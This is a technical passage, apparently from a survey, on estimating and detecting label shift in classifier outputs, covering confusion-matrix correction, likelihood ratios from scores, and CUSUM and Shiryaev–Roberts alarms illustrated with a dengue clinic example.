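Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that, with enough unshifted data, the loop returns to its starting share only if that share equals the average score. They therefore recommend setting p₀ to the average score on held-out cases instead of the fraction that are actually positive. They first recalibrate the scores on those cases, which for two classes means fitting a slope and an intercept to the log odds of the score.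 Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, has no intercept and often leaves the average score wrong.

The same researchers also showed that EM reaches the global maximum of the likelihood, though Saerens and colleagues had warned that it might stop at a local one. Each case contributes the logarithm of a linear function of p to the log-likelihood, and a sum of such terms is concave.

### The confusion matrix for many classes

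Lipton and colleagues returned to hard labels in 2018, with modern image classifiers in mind. Write **q** for the list of predicted-class rates, **p** for the list of true class shares, and M for the confusion matrix, whose columns give the fractions of each true class that receive each prediction. The law of total probability gives

**q** = M **p**, so **p** = M⁻¹ **q**.

The second equation needs M to be invertible. For two classes,

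| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Called positive | Se | 1 − Sp |
| Called negative | 1 − Se | Sp |

and the determinant is Se · Sp − (1 − Sp)(1 − Se) = J. This is why the method fails at J = 0. For any other J, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

With more classes, a classifier can be good overall and still fail this condition. If it gives the same mix of predictions for influenza as for Zika, two columns of M are equal, and influenza could replace all Zika cases without changing any predicted rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, which gives up estimating their separate shares but keeps the estimates for the others. Another option is to use the classifier's scores, since a rare class may never be the top prediction but still receive higher scores when it is present.

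Saerens and colleagues already described the confusion-matrix method as standard in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues learned of the earlier epidemiological work only after submitting their paper. Their main addition was a bound on the error. It uses a version of the matrix in which every column is multiplied by the old share of its class, and it concerns the ratios w of new to old class shares. With n labelled cases, m new cases and k classes, the squared error of the estimated ratios is, with high probability, at most

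(constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix, the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length. A small σ means some change in the class mix barely affects the predictions. The theorem's statement calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof requires the singular value. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, which is 0.30 in the running example. The dengue classifier has σ = 0.18, so the bound on its squared error is about 2.8 times as large as for a perfect classifier.

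The factor 1/σ² has the same role as 1/J² in the Rogan–Gladen variance, and it multiplies the error from both the labelled cases and the new ones. The number of input features doesn't appear in the bound because the method only has to count predictions, even when each input is an X-ray with a million pixels.

### A two-sample test on predictions

The same reduction makes detection easier. Lipton and colleagues run the classifier on held-out cases from before the possible change and on the new batch, then compare the two sets of predictions with a standard two-sample test.

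They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one sample. With no fives removed, the p-values were uniform, as they should be. With half the fives removed, the test detected the change more often than a kernel test that compared the images directly, and almost as often as an oracle that compared the true labels. Training the classifier for longer made the test more powerful.

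In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared this approach with several others on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They simulated ten types of shift, most of which altered the images with noise, rotations or adversarial changes. The only pure label shift removed 10%, 50% or all of one class. For each type, they tested batches of 10 to 10,000 new images at the 5% level and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

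They tested each class's score separately, correcting for the number of tests, and used a chi-square test on the counts of hard labels. The table gives the percentage of shifts each method detected.

| Tested on | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Hard labels, all shifts | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
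| Scores, label shift only | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The scores were the best input overall, and hard labels detected far fewer shifts at every batch size. The last row, which is the relevant one for label shift, shows much weaker detection than the average. Removing half of one class out of ten lowers its share only from 10% to 5.3%, and removing a tenth lowers it to 9.1%, so even 1,000 images often weren't enough to detect the change.

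The high averages come mostly from changes in the images themselves, which break the label shift assumption. Tests on predictions can thus detect many kinds of change, so a significant result doesn't prove that the class shares have moved. The researchers even found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, partly because the sixes are drawn a little differently, though this didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

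*Failing Conceptually* (2021) improved on some of these results by testing for changes in human-understandable concepts instead of class predictions. This method detected shifts at least as well as the tests on predictions in all the paper's comparisons.

The case against hard labels is stronger when the goal is to estimate the size of a label shift. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that maximum likelihood on calibrated scores, the approach of Saerens and colleagues, could have a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method. The advantage disappeared when maximum likelihood used only the hard labels. They also grouped the true probabilities into bins, and the error fell as they used more bins. The extra error therefore comes from rounding the scores to a yes-or-no answer, not from the method used to calculate the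 class shares.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) updates the estimated class shares after each case. This method consistently beat the maximum-likelihood methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How many cases a batch needs

Suppose the clinic wants to detect a smaller outbreak, a rise in the true share from 0.30 to 0.40, and knows the baseline exactly. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual formula comes from the normal approximation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, applies to the share of defective products:

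n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

With confirmed diagnoses, the required sample size n is about 172. With hard labels, q₀ and q₁ replace p₀ and p₁ in the calculation. The predicted-positive rate rises only from 0.336 to 0.388, so n increases to about 660.

The ratio is 3.8, slightly above 1/J² = 3.7, because hard labels vary a little more than true labels at these rates. If the clinic also has to estimate the baseline from a sample as large as the new batch, it needs about 356 confirmed diagnoses or 1,340 hard labels in each sample.

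### Batches in a stream

These calculations assume that every case in the new batch comes from after the change, but a clinic doesn't know when an outbreak will start. If the share rises to 0.40 halfway through a batch of 660, the first 330 children still reflect the old share, and the chance of detecting the rise in that batch falls from 80% to about 30%.

*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each week's test results for a year. This produces 52 estimates of prevalence, but health authorities would still need a rule for when a rise in the estimates justifies an alarm.

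Lipton and colleagues considered moving windows, which always contain the most recent cases, and left the streaming problem for future work. A long window gives precise estimates, but they are partly out of date. Rabanser and colleagues also left streams for future work, because observations close together in time are often correlated.

In the running example, the window's length affects both which changes the clinic can detect and how quickly. A batch of 47 hard labels would give the clinic 80% power to detect the full outbreak, in which the share rises to 0.68. A window of that length reaches the single-test threshold after about 32 outbreak cases on average, but it has only a 13% chance of detecting the smaller rise to 0.40, even when every case in it comes from after the change. A window of 660 can detect the smaller rise, but in the full outbreak it takes about 120 cases to reach its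 threshold. Testing after every patient would require higher thresholds, which would make both windows slower.

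## 2020 to 2024: a running likelihood ratio built from classifier scores

Testing every possible starting point for the change removes the need to choose a window length. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) does this with a change point model that Gordon Ross and Niall Adams published in 2012. After each new observation, the method splits the history in two at every possible point and compares the parts with a two-sample test. It raises an alarm if the largest difference passes a threshold.

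The threshold rises as the history grows. Ross and Adams chose it so that, if there has been no false alarm yet, the chance of one at the next observation is a small constant α. The mean time to false alarm is then about 1/α observations, so α = 0.002 gives roughly 500. Ackerman and colleagues ran an ordinary t-test at the 5% level, without such a correction, after every value from the 20th onwards, and got false alarms in about 23% of simulated sequences of 100 normal values.

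The main experiments used image classifiers. A network was trained on one group of images, such as animals, and then received a stream in which another group, such as plants, began to appear at the 60th batch. For each batch of 16 images, the monitor averaged the features in the layer just before the output and measured how far that average was from the training average. The change point model then tested for a change in this distance. The monitor didn't use the network's class scores.

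When the new group gradually replaced the old one over about 20 batches, the change point model raised no false alarms in 15 pairs of image groups. With one measure of distance, its average delay was 19.6 batches, so the replacement was nearly complete when the alarm came. An earlier method, which repeated a Mann–Whitney test on a sliding window without correction, had an average delay of 14.3 batches but raised six false alarms. But 15 streams with 59 batches without a shift in each are too few to confirm that the model can run for a long time without a false alarm.

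A follow-up, *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020), applied the same method to the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. Confidence suits the paper's problem, which is detecting a digit that the classifier had never seen. But it can be a poor choice for detecting a label shift between two known classes. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both mean 90% confidence, so if the classifier is equally confident about both classes, a change in their shares leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged.

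The change point model must also infer from the stream what has changed. Under label shift, the possible changes are known in advance, because only the class share can change.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Evans and G'Sell use this knowledge to calculate the likelihood ratio of each case directly from its score. Write A for the score and suppose, for now, that it is exactly the probability that the case is positive at the old class share. If f₀(x) is the distribution of all inputs before the change, Bayes' rule gives

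A = p₀ · f(x | Y = 1) / f₀(x) and 1 − A = (1 − p₀) · f(x | Y = 0) / f₀(x).

Label shift leaves the two class distributions unchanged, so one can solve for them here and put them into the mixture after the change:

f₁(x) = p₁ · A f₀(x)/p₀ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − A) f₀(x)/(1 − p₀).

Dividing by f₀(x) removes the distribution of the inputs altogether:

λ = (p₁/p₀ − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) · A + (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

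Saerens and colleagues had used the same ratio in their batch test. Evans and G'Sell put it into the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts updates, one case at a time. It is a straight-line function of the score, and in the running example, where the share of dengue rises from 0.30 to 0.68, it is

λ = 1.81 · A + 0.457.

The table compares it with the ratio that a monitor would use if it had only the hard label.

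| Score A | λ from the score | λ from the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.34 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| 0.90 | 2.09 | 1.59 |

A score equal to the old class share is neutral. Setting A = p₀ in the formula gives p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1, so a child with a score of 0.30 is as likely to turn up during the outbreak as before it. A score of 0.34 is only slight evidence of an outbreak, although it produces a positive hard label.

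The clinic needs only its existing classifier and values for p₀ and p₁, not a model of the joint distribution of temperature, blood counts and the other inputs.

More general methods estimate λ by comparing a sample from before the change with one from after it. Under label shift, the clinic can create the second sample before any outbreak by resampling its old labelled cases until 68% of the sample has dengue, as Evans and G'Sell point out. But these methods have to estimate a ratio over all the inputs, and they don't use the fact that the ratio is a linear function of the score.

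The formula requires scores based on the old class share, even after the outbreak has begun. If the clinic adjusts the scores to the new class share for use in diagnosis and feeds the adjusted scores into the alarm, the increase in dengue will be counted twice.

### Why good ranking is not enough

A classifier can rank the children correctly by their chance of dengue and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose the clinic's patients fall into three groups, and the classifier overestimates that chance in each.

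| True chance of dengue | Share of children before the outbreak | Correct λ | Classifier's score | λ from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 2.09 | 0.95 | 2.18 |

Before the outbreak, the log of λ averages −0.12 with the correct ratios, so the running total tends to fall. Using the classifier's scores instead raises the average to +0.10, and the total climbs although nothing has changed. A threshold that would give a false alarm every 500 cases with the correct ratios gives one roughly every 35 cases with the classifier's scores.

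The scores still contain all the information, because each one corresponds to a single true probability. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove this for any score that always rises, or always falls, with the true likelihood ratio. They applied it to particle physics, where researchers can simulate collisions but can't calculate how probable each outcome is. Calibration corrects the scores by replacing 0.20, for example, with the fraction of old cases scored 0.20 that really had dengue.

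Scores don't have to be fully calibrated to protect against false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure guarantees a minimum mean time to false alarm as long as λ averages 1 before the change. Since λ is linear in A, it averages 1 whenever the average score equals p₀. In the example, the average score is 0.41 instead of 0.30, so λ averages about 1.20 and the guarantee no longer holds. The same condition protects the CUSUM against false alarms.

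A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. One that gives every child a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, but λ is then always 1 and the alarm never sounds. Garg and colleagues note that, in general, a calibrated score can differ greatly from the true probability. Calibration does provide the exact likelihood ratio of the score itself, which can be shown by repeating the derivation with the score in place of the inputs. The alarm is therefore the best possible one based on the scores alone.

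For example, a classifier that can't tell the middle group from the top one might give both a score of 0.60, their correct average. The alarm would still work as designed, but its information per case would fall from 0.135 to 0.096 nats, and detection would take about 40% longer when false alarms are rare. Similarly, according to *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), estimates of the new class share converge at the same rate with a calibrated classifier as with the true probabilities.

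A clinic that can't recalibrate its scores has another option. It can subtract a constant from every log λ, so that the total falls before an outbreak and rises during one, and then find a suitable threshold by running the chart on old cases. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a formula for what this costs. Let Y be the adjusted step, and let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 before the change. When false alarms are rare,

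detection delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / (ω × average Y after the change).

This is Lorden's law with the information per case replaced by a quantity that can't exceed it. The two are equal only if Y is a straight-line function of the true log likelihood ratio. For the overestimated scores in the table, subtracting 0.20 from each step gives 0.132 nats, or 98% of the available 0.135. Nearly all the loss in this example came from the scores being too high overall, which subtracting a constant can correct.

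The loss is larger when a score misses part of the evidence. Itkin studied how to detect when a language model starts making things up. The learned score captured less than a quarter of the estimated information, and recalibration couldn't recover the rest.

### How close the alarm comes to the input oracle

A real classifier learns from a finite number of labelled cases, so its scores are estimates. In their 2021 preprint, Evans and G'Sell prove a theorem about how much the error in these estimates affects the alarm. The 2024 journal article omits the theorem and relies on simulations.

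Let T be the number of cases until the input oracle raises an alarm. Let T̂ be the number until the alarm of a chart that uses an estimated ratio λ̂, learned from m labelled cases. Both charts use the same threshold H. The theorem says that, with high probability once m is large,

|E(T̂) − E(T)| ≤ C · TV(λ, λ̂).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The factor C can depend on the threshold but not on m. The bound applies to both pre-change and post-change data, so it covers the mean time to false alarm and the detection delay.

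Besides independent cases, the theorem has these assumptions:

- Each chart updates R by multiplying λ or λ̂ by some function Ψ(R), and it raises an alarm when R reaches H.
- Ψ(R) is never below 1, and neither it nor its reciprocal changes abruptly. The CUSUM's max(1, R) and the Shiryaev–Roberts 1 + R both qualify.
- Both λ and λ̂ vary continuously, and their distributions have no spikes or near-spikes.
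- The distribution of λ̂ approaches that of λ as the training set grows.

For label shift, the clinic must also know p₀ and p₁, because an error in either would make λ̂ differ from λ no matter how good the scores were.

The classes can overlap. The classifier must learn the right probabilities, but it doesn't have to identify every child's disease correctly. But this also limits the theorem's guarantee, because its benchmark is the input oracle, not the label oracle. In the three-group example, the inputs provide 0.135 nats per case and true labels provide 0.306.

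The bound holds at any fixed threshold, while earlier results mostly described the limit of very high thresholds. But it gives no value for C, so a clinic can't use it to calculate how many extra cases its alarm will need. An estimated chart may respond sooner than the oracle at the same threshold simply because it raises more false alarms.

Hard labels don't meet the continuity assumption, and Evans and G'Sell cover them with a separate result that uses the label oracle.

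### Why the theorem holds

The proof extends the calculation for the Bernoulli CUSUM, which added up the average times between a few levels, to a chart that can take any value between 0 and H. Let v(r) be the average number of further cases until the alarm when the chart stands at r. The next case always counts as one. If it moves the chart to a value y below H, the average further wait is v(y). Therefore

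v(r) = 1 + ∫ v(y) k(r, y) dy, with y running from 0 to H,

where k(r, y) is the probability density of moving from r to y. Mathematicians call this a Fredholm equation of the second kind. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) uses such equations for both procedures and changes only the update function.

Write K for the operation of multiplying by k and integrating. The equation becomes v = 1 + Kv, and its solution is v = (I − K)⁻¹1, where I leaves a function unchanged. The chart with estimated ratios has its own K̂ and v̂. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

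v̂ − v = (I − K̂)⁻¹ (K̂ − K) v.

The proof then shows that two of the three factors on the right stay bounded and that the middle one shrinks.

1. The factor v is the oracle's own average waiting time, which is finite and doesn't depend on the classifier.
2. The middle factor compares where the two charts go from the same value r. One moves to Ψ(r)λ and the other to Ψ(r)λ̂. Multiplying both ratios by the same number doesn't change the total variation distance between them, so the difference is small at every r if λ̂ is distributed almost like λ.
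3. The inverse could magnify a small difference without limit if the chart might stay below H forever. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, supply the fact that rules this out. When λ is continuous, the largest eigenvalue of K is below 1, so the inverse (I − K)⁻¹ is bounded. The same is true of (I − K̂)⁻¹.

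The preprint omits the inverse sign when it writes down the solution v, but this slip doesn't affect the result.

### How many labelled cases the alarm needs

A second version of the theorem relates more directly to the classifier. If the probability density of λ is bounded, this version replaces the total variation distance with the average size of the error λ̂ − λ plus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Because λ is a linear function of the score, the average error in λ is the slope times the average error in the score. In the running example, an average error of 0.02 in the scores produces an average error of about 0.036 in λ.

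How quickly these errors shrink depends on the kind of classifier. If a model with a fixed number of parameters describes the data correctly, the errors and the bound on the gap typically shrink like 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many labelled cases.

Without such a model, the best possible rate for the average error is m^(−b/(2b + d)), where d is the number of inputs and b is the number of times the true ratio can be differentiated. With eight inputs, as in the dengue classifier, and b = 2, the rate is m^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many cases. With 150 inputs, it would take 2⁷⁷ times as many. Some classifiers never converge to the true probabilities.

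A wrong model can therefore be the better choice when labelled cases are scarce. Evans and G'Sell illustrate this with simulated data that have 150 inputs. Each class has a normal distribution, but the inputs vary and correlate differently in the two classes. They compared two standard classifiers:

- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix, the table of variances and correlations between inputs. That assumption is false here.
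- **Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA)** correctly gives each class its own matrix. It has to estimate 22,650 variances and covariances, twice as many as LDA.

Evans and G'Sell trained LDA and QDA on data sets of increasing size, put the scores into a CUSUM and set each threshold for a mean time to false alarm of about 180 cases. LDA detected the shift sooner with small training sets because QDA's estimates were too noisy, but QDA was faster with large ones because more data can't correct LDA's false assumption.

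The classifier with the smaller average error in λ always gave the alarm with the shorter delay. This held even for LDA, which doesn't meet the theorem's convergence assumption. But this was a single simulated setting, and the researchers could calculate the error only because they knew the true distributions. A clinic could instead compare classifiers by their log loss on held-out labelled cases, which is the average negative log of the probability a classifier gives to the true class. The true probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, and a classifier's excess over that minimum is its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from them.

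## The theorem linking sensitivity and specificity to the gap from a detector with labels

Some diagnostic software gives only a hard label, yes or no, without a score. The simplest alarm for a clinic with such software treats every label as a confirmed diagnosis. In the running example, a positive label then multiplies the evidence by 2.27 and a negative one by 0.46, as in the label oracle's chart. This alarm is called the uncorrected chart because its weights don't account for the classifier's mistakes.

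Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection for label shift in classification*, built their alarms on scores. Their 2021 revision has a separate result for hard labels, Corollary 1, which limits how far the uncorrected chart can be from the label oracle. Let T be the number of cases until the label oracle raises an alarm, and T̂ the number until the uncorrected chart does, with the same threshold for both. With high probability, once the classifier has enough training data,

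|E(T̂) − E(T)| ≤ C · [(1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)].

The bracket contains the two error rates added together. C can depend on the class shares and the threshold, but not on the amount of training data. The bound holds both before and after the change, so it covers the mean time to false alarm as well as the detection delay. It has these conditions:

- The cases are independent, and only the class share changes.
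- Both charts are CUSUMs.
- The clinic knows p₀ and p₁.
- The two steps on the log scale, log(p₁/p₀) and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), are rational numbers.
- Sensitivity and specificity both tend to 1 as the training set grows.

A clinic can measure both error rates, but not the error in the likelihood ratio that appears in the bound for scores.

The table shows how the error rates affect the chart designed for p₁ = 0.70, which moves up one level for each positive and down one for each negative. It gives the chart's exact averages at alarm level 5, when the true share of dengue rises from 0.30 to 0.68 and the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often.

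| Each error rate | Mean time to false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 208 | 12.3 |
| 2% | 251 | 11.8 |
| 1% | 268 | 11.6 |
| 0 (true labels) | 286 | 11.5 |

Reducing the error rates from 2% to 1% roughly halves both gaps. The gap in the false-alarm time falls from 35 cases to 18, and the gap in the delay falls from 0.33 cases to 0.16.

### Separable classes

The condition on sensitivity and specificity is the most demanding. A classifier can approach perfect sensitivity and specificity only if the classes are separable, meaning that the inputs determine the class. This would be true of dengue if, for example, every child with the disease had a platelet count below some value and every other child had a count above it.

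The probability of dengue given the inputs is then always 0 or 1. Putting these values into the formula for λ gives 0.46 and 2.27. The input oracle therefore makes the same update as the label oracle for every child, and both raise the alarm at the same case. This is why Corollary 1 can guarantee convergence to the label oracle, unlike the theorem for scores.

When the classes overlap, no classifier can close the gap. The highest J any classifier can reach is the total variation distance between the input distributions of the two classes. The two error rates add up to 1 − J, so their sum is at least 1 minus that distance, however much training data there is. In the main simulations of Evans and G'Sell, each case has two independent, normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1. When the class means differ by 1.5 on both inputs, the best possible J is 0.71, so the error rates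 add up to at least 0.29. When the means differ by only 0.5 on both inputs, the sum is at least 0.72.

Separable classes don't guarantee a perfect classifier either. If every child with dengue had a platelet count in some middle range and every other child had a count outside it, the inputs would determine the class, but a classifier with a single cut-off could never learn the rule. (Alarms based on betting, a newer family of methods, need a different condition that is also called separability.)

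### How the proof works

The proof has the same structure as the one for scores, but with a matrix in place of the integral. A chart on yes-or-no labels has two possible moves. Because the clinic knows p₀ and p₁, the uncorrected chart and the label oracle move by the same amounts and can reach the same values. If finitely many of those values lie below the threshold, each chart is a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one.

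The chart with steps of one level has just three states if the alarm level is 3. Before the outbreak, the label oracle's chart moves between them with these probabilities:

| Current level | To level 0 | To level 1 | To level 2 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

Let K be the matrix formed by the three columns before the alarm column, and let v be the list of average waits for an alarm from each level. The waits again satisfy v = 1 + Kv, or

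(I − K) v = 1,

where I is the identity matrix and the 1 on the right is a list of ones. Solving this gives average waits of 43.7, 40.4 and 29.3 cases from levels 0, 1 and 2.

Noonan points out that these averages have no explicit expressions for continuous observations. The matrix equation is exact for yes-or-no labels, and it remains practical for much larger charts. Mousavi and Reynolds used 640 states for their chart of defective items. They needed two states per level because they allowed each item to depend on the one before.

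The uncorrected chart has its own matrix, K̂, with zeros in the same places. It moves up whenever the classifier calls a case positive, so every 0.30 becomes q₀ and every 0.70 becomes 1 − q₀. With error rates of 1%, these are 0.304 and 0.696, and the average wait from level 0 falls from 43.7 to 42.2. In general, each non-zero entry changes by the difference between the predicted and true shares,

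q − p = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p,

and the size of this difference can't exceed the sum of the error rates.

It remains to show that a small change in the matrix causes only a small change in the waits. The difference between the two sets of waits has the same form as in the proof for scores:

v̂ − v = (I − K̂)⁻¹ (K̂ − K) v.

A long enough run of positives raises the alarm from any level, so the average waits are all finite and both I − K and I − K̂ have inverses. The bound follows because, as the error rates shrink, v stays fixed, the inverse stays bounded, and K̂ − K shrinks in proportion to |q − p|.

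### The condition on the steps and the restriction to the CUSUM

The condition on the logarithms keeps the number of states finite. If both steps are rational, they are whole-number multiples of a common unit, and only finitely many multiples of that unit fit between the floor and the threshold.

Taken literally, however, the condition rules out any pair of class shares that a clinic could write as decimals, because the natural logarithm of a rational number other than 1 is never rational. The proof requires only that the ratio of the two steps be rational, since rescaling the chart changes nothing. With p₀ = 0.30 and p₁ = 0.70, the steps are irrational (about 0.847 and −0.847), but their ratio is −1. The small adjustment to p₁ that Reynolds and Stoumbos introduced serves the same purpose.

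The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has no such finite set of values because it adds 1 before each multiplication. With p₁ = 0.70, a run of negatives takes it from 0 to 0.43, 0.61, 0.69 and so on towards 0.75, without repeating a value, whereas the same run returns the CUSUM to its floor. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure therefore has no finite matrix. The theorem for scores doesn't cover it on hard labels either, because that theorem requires a continuous likelihood ratio.

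This restriction comes from the method of proof and can be removed. A long enough run of positives also makes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raise an alarm from any starting value. The average waits are therefore bounded, and the equation for v̂ − v still holds if K and K̂ act on bounded functions instead of lists of numbers. This gives a bound of the same form for Shiryaev–Roberts and for a CUSUM whose steps have an irrational ratio.

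### Errors that cancel

The sum of the error rates is only an upper limit on the difference between q and p, because false positives and false negatives partly offset each other. If the share before the outbreak is p*, where they cancel completely, the uncorrected chart has exactly the same mean time to false alarm as the label oracle, even with a poor classifier. But the errors can't also cancel after the outbreak unless J = 1, because the predicted share rises by only J times as much as the true share.

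For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95.7% has p* = 0.30. At alarm level 5, the mean time to false alarm is 286 cases, the same as with true labels, but the delay is 14.4 cases instead of 11.5. If the clinic checked only the number of positive calls and false alarms on ordinary days, it would find nothing wrong, and the longer delay would appear only in an outbreak.

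### How the gap grows with the threshold

C doesn't depend on the training data, but it can become very large as the threshold rises. The next table compares true labels with a classifier that has error rates of 1%.

| Alarm level | False-alarm time, true labels | False-alarm time, 1% errors | Delay, true labels | Delay, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 286 | 268 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 20,900 | 17,900 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
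| 15 | 1.45 million | 1.13 million | 39.2 | 39.9 |

Between levels 5 and 15, the gap in the false-alarm time grows from 18 cases to about 320,000, while the gap in the delay grows from 0.2 cases to 0.7. This is because the false-alarm time rises exponentially with the threshold on the log scale and the delay rises only linearly, as Wang and Xie show for the CUSUM in general. A C large enough for the false-alarm time at level 15 is therefore too large to be a useful guide to the delay.

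The gap in the false-alarm time also grows as a proportion of the total, from 6% to 22%. But a slightly higher threshold would make up for a 22% loss and add less than one case to the delay, because delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm time.

The size that the proof can guarantee is much worse than the actual gap. Its last step relies on a standard type of result about how errors in a linear equation affect the solution. For matrices, the lecture notes in the University of Minnesota's *Error and Sensitivity Analysis for Systems of Linear Equations* give the relative change in the solution as at most

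a / (1 − a), where a = ‖(I − K)⁻¹‖ · ‖K̂ − K‖,

provided that a is below 1. The double bars denote the size of a matrix, which one can measure here by its largest row sum, ignoring signs. By this measure, the inverse has a size equal to the label oracle's average wait from the floor, and K̂ − K has a size of 2|q − p|.

At alarm level 5 with error rates of 1%, a is 286 × 0.008 = 2.3, so the formula gives no guarantee. With error rates of 0.1%, it guarantees that the false-alarm time changes by no more than 30%, although the actual change is about 0.7%. At level 10, the formula applies only if both error rates are below about 6 in 100,000. A clinic that wants false alarms to be rare therefore can't get a useful number from this argument, even with an excellent classifier.

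### Equal thresholds

Corollary 1 also concerns charts with equal thresholds, whereas a fair comparison of delays requires equal false-alarm times. With error rates of 10%, the uncorrected chart at level 5 has a delay of 13.3 cases, only 1.8 more than with true labels, but it raises a false alarm after 156 cases on average, compared with 286 with true labels. Raising the alarm level to 6 lengthens that average to 320 cases and the delay to 16.7. When the false-alarm times are similar, the classifier's errors therefore add about five cases to the delay.

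The same problem affects charts built on scores. In the 2020 simulations, Evans and G'Sell estimated the likelihood ratio from 50 samples of 2,000 labelled cases each and gave every chart the threshold that gives the optimal chart a false-alarm time of about 1,500 cases. In one setting, the middle 80% of the estimated charts had false-alarm times from 727 to 2,088 cases and delays from 161 to 247. Charts with shorter delays also tended to raise false alarms sooner, because overestimating the likelihood ratio shortens both times.

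The limit doesn't depend on this choice. As the error rates approach zero, the uncorrected chart's false-alarm time and delay both approach the label oracle's at every threshold, so any advantage the chart gets from more frequent false alarms also disappears.

### Dengue and other overlapping classes

The 2024 journal article leaves out Corollary 1 too. In it, Evans and G'Sell say only that they expect the alarm to approach optimal performance as the classifier's scores approach the true probabilities.

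Dengue and other fevers are unlikely to be separable with the clinic's measurements. The classifier's AUC, the chance that a random child with dengue gets a higher score than a random child without it, is about 0.8, and separable classes would allow an AUC of 1. More inputs don't seem to help much, since adding variables to the model didn't improve its predictions in earlier research that the article cites.

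The matrix equation holds for any sensitivity and specificity, so it is still useful for such a classifier. A clinic that has measured both can calculate q₀ and q₁, put them into the matrix and solve for the exact averages without a bound. For the dengue classifier (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.82), the uncorrected chart at alarm level 5 has a mean time to false alarm of 165 cases and a delay of 23.8, compared with 286 and 11.5 for true labels.

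## What fixed error rates cost and how to correct for them

Dengue and other fevers overlap, so more training data won't remove the classifier's errors. Evans and G'Sell note that an alarm that treats the classifier's hard labels as correct never performs as well as even the input oracle. The clinic can't change the error rates, but it can choose weights that account for them. It can then use the sensitivity, the specificity and the two class shares to calculate how much the errors still limit detection.

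### The corrected chart

The uncorrected chart counts a positive call as a 100% chance of dengue and a negative call as a 0% chance. Before the outbreak, the actual chance is 62.5% after a positive call and 13.6% after a negative one.

Putting these into the formula for scores, λ = 1.81 · A + 0.457, gives ratios of 1.59 for a positive call and 0.70 for a negative one. These are the likelihood ratios of the hard labels, q₁/q₀ and (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The corrected chart is a CUSUM that adds the log of the corresponding ratio for each call.

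| | Uncorrected chart | Corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a positive call | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Ratio for a negative call | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Break-even rate k | 0.489 | 0.433 |

The last row gives the rate of positive calls at which the chart neither rises nor falls on average. The Bernoulli CUSUM subtracts this rate, k, for each case when it runs as a count, so correcting for the error rates means changing k and choosing a new threshold.

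For the alarm to work, k must lie between q₀ and q₁, so that the count tends to fall before the outbreak and rise once it starts. The corrected chart always meets this condition if J is above zero, even if the classes overlap and the classifier is poor, because a log likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The uncorrected chart's k lies between p₀ and p₁, so it may fall outside the range from q₀ to q₁.

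### How much information the errors remove

Even with the right weights, the hard labels contain less information than the true labels. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. When two distributions pass through the same noisy process, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them can't increase. Here the distributions are the class mixes before and after the outbreak, and the noisy process is the classifier, whose error rates stay the same.

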